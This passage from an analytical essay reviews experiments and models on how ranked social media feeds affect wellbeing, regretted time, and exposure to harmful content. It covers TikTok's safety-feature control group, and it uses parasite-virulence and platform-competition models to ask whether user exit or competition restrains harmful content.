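Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys in people's feeds to ask how they felt in the moment. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts rated their anger 5 points lower and their sadness nearly 4 points lower on 100-point scales. Participants who saw more flagged posts reported increases of similar size. Ratings of calm and excitement did not detectably change. So hostile posts make people feel worse while they scroll, as Milli and colleagues found for single tweets. The effect was probably brief, because a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in the emotions participants associated with social media over the past week.

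There is very little randomized evidence on whether ranking affects wellbeing over longer periods. In some experiments, people deactivate their accounts, but this removes contact with friends and access to news as well as the ranking, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues come closest to a direct test, and they found that switching ranking on or off had no significant effect on self-reported life satisfaction. Based on the reported p-values, life satisfaction could have fallen by up to about 0.10 standard deviations after people switched ranking on, or risen by up to about 0.03 after they switched it off. A large average effect over seven weeks is therefore unlikely, at least for adults like the participants, whose average age was about 50.

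Changing which posts a feed favours hasn't clearly improved wellbeing either. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternative rankings on three platforms for six months and found no effect on wellbeing. In the 2026 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, people even reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression when an extension hid toxic posts.

Users' own accounts vary more. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reviews studies in which ranked feeds helped people find support, advice and others who had lived with mental illness. It also cites studies in which users said feeds had triggered or worsened their distress. If a feed helps some people and hurts others, an experiment that reports only the average may show no effect.

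The published evidence therefore gives no good reason to think that ranking lowers the average adult's life satisfaction. There is much less evidence on teenagers and people who mainly watch short videos. No published randomized trial appears to isolate the effect of ranking on the wellbeing of either group.

### Time that people regret

Ranking keeps people on a platform for longer, as the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and the Indian video app showed. On X, 82% of the people who switched ranking on said they used the platform at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed. But none of these experiments seems to have measured how much of the extra time people regretted.

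Extra time on a platform can come with either more or less regret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone spends 40 minutes a day on a chronological feed and regrets a quarter of it, or 10 minutes. A ranked feed keeps this person for 60 minutes. If they still regret a quarter of the time, that is 15 minutes a day. But if the ranked feed is better at finding videos they care about and they regret only 15% of the time, that is 9 minutes. A researcher who measured only time spent would see 60 minutes in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

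Some users seem to feel trapped. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* describes a study whose participants compared feeds to "dopamine slot machines" and believed they had no control over them. They blamed specific interface features as well as ranking, and some of those features could hold people's attention even in a chronological feed. Researchers running future ranking experiments could easily ask participants at the end of each day which visits they wished they had skipped.

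### The few who see the most

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see, and how much ranking is to blame. For example, Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Far fewer people noticed the company's estimate that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

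Share counts can mislead in the same way. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake-news sites, compared with 2.5% of clicks overall. Budak and colleagues interpret the recent evidence as showing that ranking, on average, steers people towards more moderate content and shows extreme content mainly to those who have looked for it.

Exposure is also very uneven. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

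This is a strong argument against the idea that ranked feeds mislead the public at large. It is less reassuring about the people who see the most misleading content. Budak and colleagues think the risk of real-world harm is greatest in that group, and they want to hold platforms accountable for it. Their review also leaves out mental health, so their argument doesn't cover a depressed teenager whose feed fills up with videos about despair.

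Ordinary experiments can easily miss severe harm to a small group. Suppose a ranked feed lowers wellbeing by a full standard deviation in one user out of 200 and doesn't affect anyone else. Average wellbeing falls by only 0.005 standard deviations. A standard two-group experiment would need about 1.25 million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this, about 250 times as many as Gauthier and colleagues had. If researchers could identify a group in which one person in five was affected, they would need only about 800 participants from that group.

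### TikTok's test of a safety feature

Platforms can run experiments large enough to detect rare harm. In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos, on subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting, that could be harmful when someone watches many of them. The company withheld the safeguard from a random 10% of American users, about 15 million people, as a control group. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes a confidential 2023 company document that describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

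The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State whom TikTok's software selected in January 2022 and who died by suicide the following month. In August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal questioned TikTok about the test in a letter that gives figures from the company's internal review (U.S. Senate, 2026). Nasca viewed 7,563 videos in the last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. Of these, 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles. Nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules against normalising suicide or self-harm, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026).

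The senators accept that companies commonly test whether a feature works. They object that TikTok seemed most interested in whether the safeguard would reduce engagement, and that it included minors in the test. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, makes a similar complaint in a lawsuit. TikTok answers that some users may keep "the original experience" during a test, and that this doesn't make the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

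The lawsuit also concerns "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting a user's recommendations. James alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers, a version that did nothing, as Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*. The company allegedly compared how long these users and others stayed on the site, and looked at the effect on advertising revenue. A product manager had objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users transparency and control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

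Nasca's case shows how narrow a ranked feed can become for one person, but it doesn't establish that the missing safeguard contributed to the death. Among 15 million people, some will die by suicide whatever their feeds contain. Someone already unhappy may watch more sad videos, which leads the software to recommend more of them. It is also unclear how well the safeguard worked for the users who had it.

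Comparing the control group with everyone else could answer some of these questions. The senators asked for the complete results by 1 September 2026, but TikTok doesn't appear to have published them. Despite the size of the test, the results might show only how many harmful videos the safeguard kept out of people's feeds, because the documents quoted so far mention measures of how much people used the app but not of their health.

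### Slow and shared effects

Budak and colleagues point out that effects on attitudes and beliefs tend to fade quickly, so harm is unlikely to build up in people who see little false content. For people who see it every week, the outcome depends on how quickly the effects fade. Suppose that each week with a feed shifts an attitude by an amount a, and that a fraction d of the accumulated shift fades each week. After n weeks, the total shift is

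(a/d) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

which approaches a/d in the long run. The table shows how much of that long-run effect an experiment would capture.

| Share that fades each week | After 7 weeks | After 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 52% | 75% |
| 2% | 13% | 23% |

Finding no effect over three months is therefore good evidence against effects that fade within weeks, but weak evidence against effects that build up over years. An effect on X could also persist because people continue to receive new posts from the accounts they began to follow.

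Experiments on individuals also miss changes that reach both the treatment and control groups, such as ruder posts by politicians. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a simulation to look for a change in a whole debate. They modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. In the model, ranking determines which posts a user sees, and the user then decides whether to retweet them. They fitted the model to each month's retweets, then replaced the ranking with a chronological feed.

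In every month, users with the chronological feed spread their retweets over more accounts, and different groups of politicians and outlets had more of their audience in common. Simulated prompts to think about accuracy had essentially no effect on the separation between audiences. An experiment that measures each person's attitudes isn't designed to detect a change in audience overlap, because overlap is a property of the whole network.

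But the simulation takes the posts of politicians and outlets as given, so it can't include any change in what they write. It also generally made the debate look more segregated than it was. Separating audiences isn't harmful in itself, but it would make people worse off if it left them with false beliefs or cut them off from useful information, and the model doesn't measure either.

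## Do users who leave restrain harmful content?

Someone who feels worse after an hour on a feed can stop using it. If enough people did, platforms might have to make their feeds less harmful. Biologists have studied how the movement of hosts affects parasites, and the effect depends on the kind of movement. A parasite that needs its host to walk around and meet others does badly if the host is too ill to get up, so it should evolve to be milder. But when hosts from different places mix more widely, more damaging parasites tend to do better. A user who leaves a platform is more like a host that dies than like either of these cases.

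### When hosts die of something else

A parasite gains little by sparing a host that will probably be eaten next week anyway. A higher death rate from other causes should therefore favour parasites that spread quickly and do more damage. In the earlier example with a square-root curve, the optimal virulence equals the death rate from other causes plus the recovery rate. If the recovery rate is 0.08 per day, raising that death rate from 0.02 to 0.12 doubles the optimum from 0.10 to 0.20.

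Cressler and colleagues call this one of the most widely accepted predictions of the trade-off hypothesis, but they found surprisingly few tests of it, and the results conflicted. Nidelet, Koella and Kaltz (2009) found some support for it in *Effects of shortened host life span*. They infected *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, with a bacterium, killed all the hosts after either 11 or 14 days, and used the bacteria to infect new hosts. After 13 rounds, they grew small populations from single infected cells. 32% of the populations with parasites from the early-killing group died out, compared with 18% for the late-killing group. However, an earlier test on larger populations found no significant difference.

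Other experiments have found the opposite. When researchers repeatedly replaced 80% of a population of water fleas, the fleas' parasite became milder, possibly because fewer fleas caught several strains at once, which reduced competition between the strains. In *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite*, Silva and Koella (2025) bred a mosquito parasite for six host generations, passing it on either early or late in the infection. The parasites that had spent longer in each host killed mosquitoes sooner, although the theory predicted they would become milder.

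The theory also has an exception when predators catch the sickest animals first. A parasite that does more damage then makes its host more likely to be eaten, so some models predict milder parasites.

Ordinary turnover on a platform, such as people leaving because they have a new job or their friends have lost interest, is the counterpart of death from other causes. High turnover makes it less worthwhile to keep any one user satisfied, so it may worsen exploitation. Only departures caused by harm give the platform a reason to limit that harm. This is an inference from theory, and the experiments are too mixed to support it strongly.

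### What a platform would choose

Suppose, purely for illustration, that all items in a feed have the same level of harm, h, and that a user's engagement per day is √h. Users leave at a rate of x + ch per day, where x is ordinary turnover and c is the extra exit that each unit of harm causes. The average user stays for 1/(x + ch) days, so the platform's total engagement per user is

√h / (x + ch)

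Setting the derivative to zero gives x + ch = 2ch, so the total peaks at h = x/c. The table uses c = 0.001 and compares two levels of ordinary turnover.

| Harm (h) | Engagement per day | Average stay if x = 0.001 | Total if x = 0.001 | Total if x = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 800 days | 400 | 222 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 500 days | 500 | 333 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 333 days | 471 | 354 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 200 days | 400 | 333 |

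Doubling ordinary turnover moves the best level of harm from 1 to 2. Doubling c instead would move it from 1 to 0.5.

The creator of a single item has a different incentive from the company. With x = 0.001 and every item at h = 1, if one item in a thousand becomes four times as harmful, its engagement doubles. Average harm in the feed rises only from 1 to 1.003, which shortens the average stay by less than a day, and that loss is spread across all the items. If every item did the same, total engagement per user would fall from 500 to 400. Creators will therefore have the company's reason for restraint only if the company builds it into the ranking.

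The model exaggerates how much a platform needs harm, because harmless content gets no engagement in it. If harmless content got 1 unit of engagement a day and harm added √h to that, the platform's optimal level of harm would be about 0.17 instead of 1. The platform would still gain from a little harm, and higher turnover would still raise the optimal level.

Departures can also weaken this restraint over time by changing who is left. Suppose that half of a platform's users dislike hostile posts and stay for a year on average, while the other half don't mind them and stay for four. If nobody new joins, about 82% of the users remaining after two years will be people who don't mind. The company would then lose fewer users over hostile posts than before.

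### Staying because everyone else does

In this model, people leave in proportion to the harm they suffer. But someone who leaves alone also loses touch with the people who stay. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this with more than 1,000 American college students. The students made choices about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. The table gives the average amounts for current users.

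| Who would deactivate | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Student wants $55 | Student wants $47 |
| The student, while other participants on campus receive the same request | Student wants $39 | Student wants $37 |
| All participants on campus | Student would pay $24 | Student would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user therefore wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product they wish did not exist. Among users who wished their platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5% of the students wanted a world without map apps, so they didn't dislike apps in general.

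The trap can catch even people with perfect self-control who know exactly what they are getting into, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an early version of the study.

The size of the trap is uncertain. When students made choices involving money, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it when researchers asked them directly. Students are also unusually active users, and they may resent an app for the time it takes or the pressure to post, even if they don't object to its content.

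Still, people do stay on platforms they would like to see disappear. A company can even keep users by making things worse for those who leave, as Donaldson (2026) also points out in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* For example, TikTok doesn't show comments to people without accounts, and X doesn't show them full threads.

In the illustration, fear of missing out could lower c by keeping unhappy users from leaving. If it halved c and left x unchanged, the company's best level of harm would double. But fear of missing out could also keep bored users from leaving. If it halved both x and c, the best level of harm would stay the same and users would stay twice as long. The experiment doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, since it didn't compare people's reasons for leaving.

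Users may also leave in bursts. About 90% of users placed a positive value on their own account when everyone else stayed, but only about 70% did when other students might leave too. A platform could therefore lose few users to harm for years and then many in a short time, and the low exit rate beforehand would give the company little warning.

### Habit

Someone who isn't afraid of missing out may still find it hard to stop using an app. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied about 2,000 American adults in 2020, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. While they were being paid, these people used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the comparison group. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three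 weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

So for every 100 minutes that people gave up while the payments lasted, they gave up about 55 more in the next six weeks. Because of habit, a platform that drives someone away for a while can also lose some of that person's time after they come back. But habit also means that a platform gains from content that people find hard to put down, since extra use today leads to extra use later.

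Another group could set daily time limits that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that reduced their use and kept them through the final weeks. The whole group reduced its use by an average of 22 minutes a day. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

Overuse varies widely from person to person. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The people who overuse an app the most are likely to see the most advertisements, so a company that sells advertising has the least reason to let them leave.

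A time limit is a partial form of exit, but it may give the ranking software very little information. Someone who watches for half an hour before reaching the limit has still reacted to every video they watched, and those reactions may not show which videos made the limit necessary.

The estimates come from volunteers during the first year of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most of these apps. The study also didn't test ranking, so it can't show how much of the overuse comes from ranking. People can also spend more time on an app than they would like and still benefit from it overall.

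### Losses that take two years to appear

Over periods of weeks, harmful content seems to keep people on a platform. If it quickly drove them away, companies would notice and rank it lower. When a browser extension hid toxic posts, people spent less time on Facebook. Engagement ranking as a whole also keeps people for longer. For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for a long time. These users spent much less time there and were less likely to keep coming back, even after months or years. On Twitter, such users saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

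Jonathan Stray argues in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That's a reasonable presumption, but many of the students who would have paid to switch TikTok off for everyone also kept returning to it.

Ranking by engagement alone isn't the best way to keep users, though. Most platforms also use quality signals, such as a prediction that a post is clickbait. Facebook removed many of these signals from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered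 and risen above that of a comparison group.

These are probably the best public examples of a platform benefiting from restraint. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report how large Facebook's two-year loss was, and the most important signals there concerned clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. Clickbait disappoints people as soon as they open it, but they may never leave over a falsehood they don't detect or an insult they enjoy.

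The usual tests are also too short to detect a loss that takes two years to appear. Cunningham and colleagues say that tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks, and that team goals typically cover 6 to 12 months. Ravi Iyer, another co-author and a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a gain in two years.

In the illustration, suppose that x and c are both 0.001, but a short test detects only a tenth of the exit that harm causes. The company would then take c to be 0.0001 and choose h = 10 instead of 1. Engagement per user would rise at first, but the eventual total would be about 290 instead of 500, so the company would lose money by harming its users.

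Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), all at Meta, took a more direct approach in *Retentive Relevance*. They showed users a video from their feed and asked how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Adding the answers to a model that already used extensive data on each user's behaviour raised its accuracy from 78% to 83% in predicting who would return the next day. Asking whether the video had been worth the user's time did not improve accuracy.

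That second result counts against the idea that users restrain harmful content by leaving. If people left soon after wasting their time, the answers should have helped predict who came back. Regret might still build up over months, which a one-day forecast can't detect.

Meta's researchers then ranked videos higher or lower according to the predicted answer about returning. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03%, while reported content fell by about 1.4% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. Users seem to have benefited, and the company seems to have gained slightly. But someone who can't stop watching might also answer "very likely", so intending to return doesn't show that a user is well off.

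Ranking can undo a company's attempt to reduce harm. Luo and Yao (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to curb late-night use. The campaign instead raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. It had promoted content that users liked more than the software had predicted, and the software learned from their reactions and changed what it recommended.

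### Would it help to make leaving easier?

Data portability rules let people take a copy of their posts, photos or contacts to another service. European data protection law has included such a right since 2018. Interoperability rules require services to exchange messages or posts, as email providers do, so that people who leave a service can still hear from friends who stay.

The experiment with students suggests that portability alone won't do much, because the students feared losing contact with other people, not their old videos. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, offer more evidence that it matters who else moves. In January 2025, days before a planned American ban on TikTok, they asked 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 how much they would have to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat. Participants answered once assuming that they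 alone left TikTok and once assuming that the ban removed everyone. The share who valued Instagram more under the ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points. For YouTube and Snapchat the difference was about 16 points.

In a follow-up survey, the expected movement of creators mattered most for YouTube, and the expected movement of friends mattered most for Snapchat. A portable contact list can help people find friends who are on a new service, but it doesn't bring over the creators a video feed depends on. Interoperability could keep both friends and creators within reach, and it would also reduce the fear of missing out.

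Interoperability might not make the original platform less harmful, however, because it makes leaving easier for people who are bored as well as for those who leave because of harm. In the illustration, doubling both x and c does not change the best level of harm. Interoperability would restrain the platform only if it mainly helped people who leave because of harm. Someone who leaves but still receives the same posts could also remain exposed to the harmful ones, depending on how the new service ranks them.

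People can also arrange to leave together without new rules. More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to a combined hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut from the two apps, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. Earlier studies of people who left alone found increases of 0.9 to 4.1 minutes. The challenge had no randomized control group, and Nomo, a company that Bursztyn founded to encourage shared breaks from social media, supplied data for the study. If the figure is roughly right, groups that leave together move most of that time to other social apps, and how much harm they escape depends on what those apps show them.

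## Does competition make content more or less harmful?

When the Chicago students spent less time on TikTok and Instagram, they spent most of the freed time on other social apps. A company that gives up some engagement to make its feed less harmful may lose users' time to rivals in the same way, and a creator who tones down a headline may lose readers to one who doesn't. Biologists have studied this problem in hosts that carry several parasites. A parasite that harms its host less benefits only if its rivals don't use up the resources it leaves.

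### Several parasites in one host

Theorists model shared hosts in two main ways. In superinfection, a host carries one strain at a time, but a faster-growing strain can drive out the resident. In coinfection, several strains divide the host's resources. Both usually favour more virulence than single infections do. Host deaths from other causes usually favour greater virulence too, but superinfection can reverse this effect, as Cressler and colleagues explain. When more hosts die early, fewer carry the parasite, so takeovers become rarer and milder strains may do better.

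Frank compares coinfection to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each of them gains by grazing more animals. Let x be how heavily one strain exploits the host, y the average for all the parasites in that host, and a the damage done by each unit of exploitation. The strain's success is

w = (x / y) × (1 − a·y)

The first part is the strain's share of the host's yield, and the second is how much the host still yields after the damage.

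Suppose that two unrelated strains share a host equally, and each exploits it at a level where a·x = 0.1. Each has a success of 0.9. If the first strain triples its exploitation, the average of a·x rises to 0.2. The first strain's success rises to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and the second's falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the first strain gains by exploiting the host more, even though the host yields less.

To find where this stops, Frank uses relatedness, r, which measures how much the average y rises when x rises by one unit. If all the parasites in a host are identical, r is 1. With two equally common, unrelated strains it is 1/2, and with ten it is 1/10. A small increase in x then changes w at the rate

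1/y − r·x/y² − a

At equilibrium no strain gains by changing, so this rate is zero, and all strains exploit the host at the same level, z. Replacing x and y with z gives (1 − r)/z = a, or

a·z = 1 − r

- If r = 1, the favoured level of damage is zero. A strain that has the host to itself already gets everything the host yields.
- If r = 0.5, it is 0.5. Each strain ends up with a success of 0.5, although both would have had 0.9 if they had stayed at the milder level.
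- If r = 0, which is the limit for a very large number of unrelated strains, it is 1, and the host yields nothing.

The result for r = 1 looks like the old belief that parasites become harmless, but it comes from a simplification. In this formula, damage wins a strain a larger share of the host and never increases the total that spreads. Frank also adds relatedness to the model in which transmission rises with virulence as vⁿ. If each strain's transmission depends on its own virulence and the host's death rate depends on the average, the optimum becomes

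v = n/(r − n) × (μ + γ)

With n = 0.5 and μ + γ = 0.10 per day, a strain alone in its host should evolve a virulence of 0.10, as before. The optimum rises to 0.20 at r = 0.75 and to 0.50 at r = 0.6. At r = 0.5, when a strain shares its host with a single unrelated strain, there is no optimum and selection favours ever more damage.

### When virulent strains win, and when they don't

The theory assumes that doing more damage helps a strain beat its rivals, which seems to be true of *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a malaria parasite of rodents. Bell, de Roode and colleagues found in *Within-Host Competition in Genetically Diverse Malaria Infections* (2006) that the more virulent a strain was than its rival, the less it suffered from competition. Winning inside the host also helped a strain spread. In *Virulence and competitive ability in genetically diverse malaria infections* (2005), the mix of strains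 in mosquitoes closely followed the mix in the blood they had fed on.

A related parasite, *Plasmodium yoelii*, behaves differently. In *Within-host Competition Does Not Select for Virulence in Malaria Parasites*, Abkallo, Tangena and colleagues (2015) infected mice with a mild strain and a moderately virulent one. The more virulent strain crowded out the mild one for about ten days, but the mild strain recovered and had completely replaced it by day 20. Neither strain killed any mice alone, but together they killed three out of four. More virulent strains didn't infect more mosquitoes either. So competing strains can harm their host more than either would alone, even when competition gives virulence no lasting advantage.

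The outcome of competition also depends on starting numbers. Ben-Ami and Routtu (2013), in *The expression and evolution of virulence in multiple infections*, gave water fleas mixtures of bacterial samples. More virulent samples usually produced more spores, but two that killed their hosts equally fast did very differently in competition. One almost shut out its rivals when it made up half of the starting dose, while the other did so reliably only when it made up 90% and lost badly to a milder rival from an equal start.

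These experiments show which strains win, but not whether sharing a host makes parasites evolve to do more damage. *Experimental evolution of Plasmodium yoelii in single and helminth-coinfected mice* (Dusuel, Bourbon and colleagues, 2025) says that experiments on how parasites adapt to coinfected hosts are mostly missing. *The most virulent parasite determines virulence in coinfection* (Rafaluk, Pike and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 19 experiments, found that two parasites together did about as much immediate harm as the worse of the two did alone, and clearly less than the sum of their separate harms.

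Competition can even make an infection milder if the parasites have to cooperate to exploit the host. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases iron-gathering molecules that any of its neighbours can use. Harrison, Browning and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, injected caterpillars with bacteria that make these molecules, with a mutant that doesn't, or with both. The producers killed their hosts in 12 hours on average, two hours sooner than the mutant, and the mixture fell in between. The mutant grew better in the mixture than alone because it could use iron the producers had gathered. Rumbaugh, Trivedi and colleagues (2012), in *Kin selection, quorum sensing and virulence in pathogenic bacteria*, found in mice that mixing strains likewise favoured a mutant that benefits from cooperation without contributing to it.

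The effect of competition therefore depends on who benefits from the damage. Frank gives the example of a parasite that spreads through sores. If every strain in the host spreads equally well from each sore, no strain gains on its rivals by causing more sores, and relatedness stops mattering. Such shared benefits seem less common in a feed, where most harmful posts attract attention to themselves without help from other creators.

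### Creators who share an audience

Applying Frank's formula to a feed is an inference, but it gives a rough idea of which creators have a reason to hold back. Creators all depend on a common resource, the user's willingness to keep opening the app. If one source becomes more harmful, the average harm in the feed rises in proportion to that source's share of what the user sees, so that share corresponds to r in the formula.

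Success in a feed doesn't depend entirely on beating rivals, however. A more general version of Frank's model covers this. If L is the fraction of a parasite's success that depends on competition inside the host, the favoured level of damage is

L(1 − r) / (L(1 − r) + r)

The table applies this to users whose sources all have equal shares of the feed.

| Number of sources | r | Damage if L = 1 | Damage if L = 0.1 |
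|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

In the model, two sources that share a reader have good reason to limit the harm they do, especially if they hardly compete. When the reader has 200 sources, each has almost no reason to hold back, even if competition is weak. The exact numbers are not very informative, because the model assumes that creators win attention by doing damage, and many win it by being funny or useful.

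Following only a few accounts may not be enough to get this protection, because ranking can fill the feed with posts from strangers. If half the posts come from strangers, five equally active accounts that someone follows each supply 10% of the feed instead of 20%, so each has less to lose by driving that person away.

Many creators who use the same format can also behave like one parasite. Suppose a personalised feed shows someone almost nothing but mocking clips, made by 200 different people. If the clips drive that viewer away, nearly all the lost views would have gone to mocking clips, though no creator could have prevented the loss alone.

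A subscription works differently, by changing what creators compete for. A newsletter writer earns the same $5 a month whether a subscriber reads for two minutes a day or twenty. If a rival takes an hour of the subscriber's attention, the writer loses no income unless the subscriber cancels. L in the formula is therefore close to zero, and the writer has a reason for restraint even if the subscriber also follows 200 free accounts. If a writer's work makes a reader miserable and the reader cancels, most of the loss falls on that writer.

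Paid subscriptions protect readers only from harm they notice and dislike. Someone may pay for a newsletter because it flatters them with false claims about their opponents. Writers also have to find subscribers, often by posting in the same ranked feeds as everyone else, so their free posts may be harsher than what they send to paying readers.

### Platforms that share a user's day

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model the same conflict between companies. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but it makes each extra minute more tempting once people have joined. Users know this when they decide which platforms to join. They then divide a limited amount of time among those platforms, and each platform earns money in proportion to the time it gets.

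When users have a second platform to choose from, they can more easily refuse to join a bad service, which gives platforms a reason to be less addictive. But competition also gives each platform a reason to be more addictive, because it can take users' time from its rival that way. Which effect is stronger depends on how scarce users' time is.

Ichihashi and Kim plot an example in which spending time a on a platform with addictiveness d gives the user a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a − d)), minus 0.5 for each unit of time spent. With a single harmless platform (d = 0), the user would want to spend 0.69 units of time. The table shows the results of their equations for one user who has less than 0.69 units available and another who has more.

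| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A user with little time gives all of it to a single platform anyway, so that platform gains nothing from being addictive. When there is a second platform, the two compete for the user's time by becoming more addictive, and the user ends up worse off despite having more choice. A user with more time is better off with two platforms, because a single one becomes so addictive that it is barely worth joining.

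Adding platforms has much the same effect as making time scarcer. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competition makes matters worse regardless of how much time users have, and the companies would earn more if they agreed on a limit. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to the tragedy of the commons, but note that users, unlike a pasture, can refuse to take part.

In this model, platforms that charge users a fixed price have no reason to be addictive, because extra minutes no longer bring in money. Users aren't necessarily better off, though, because they have to pay for the better service. For example, if a user has one unit of time and gives up nothing by spending it on the platforms, two free, somewhat addictive platforms leave the user with a benefit of 0.56, compared with 0.48 after fees from two harmless ones that charge.

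Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a 2024 model in which a platform can profit from harmful content if it sells advertising but not if it sells subscriptions, because people will pay less for a service that makes them feel worse. They show in an appendix that the result for subscriptions changes if a platform is worth more to each user when other people use it more. Harmful content that keeps some people posting could then make the service more valuable to others, so a subscription company might have a reason to keep it.

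Companies may not choose subscriptions even if users would be better off with them. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) model users who learn about a product from advertisements, some of whom naively think the advertisements are more informative than they are. Unless the naive users are nearly as astute as the rest, the platform profits most from a free plan full of advertisements aimed at the naive users, and the more sophisticated users stay away. Both groups are then worse off in the model than they would be under subscription, but the loss comes from the advertisements rather than from harmful posts.

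### When a rival reduces harm

Some economists and lawyers expect competition to make content less harmful. Northwest Education's *A New Promising Solution to Social Media Addiction* summarises a paper by the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton and two co-authors, who argue that without meaningful competition companies have no reason to make their content less addictive. They want antitrust enforcement to open the market to healthier alternatives.

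In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition would reduce addictiveness to zero if each user could join only one of several platforms, because users would choose the least addictive. This could describe a parent choosing a child's first app, but not someone who already has five apps and chooses among them several times a day.

Users also have to recognise the harm before they choose a platform. In *Addictive Platform Design*, Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) model a dominant platform and a smaller rival. Some users take harm into account when choosing between them, and others ignore it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the proportion of each matters. Suppose the dominant platform has 100 users and earns 1 + h from each, where h is the level of harm, from 0 to 1. Users who ignore harm always stay. The others leave if h goes above 0.5 without a rival, or above 0.1 with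 one.

| Users who ignore harm | Most profitable h without a rival | Most profitable h with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the middle row, the platform without a rival earns 150 by keeping everyone and 120 by exploiting the 60 who would stay regardless. With a rival, it earns only 110 by keeping everyone, so it lets the careful users leave and exploits the rest. In Banchio and colleagues' full model, the careful users gain nothing by moving, because the rival shows them as much harmful content as they will tolerate.

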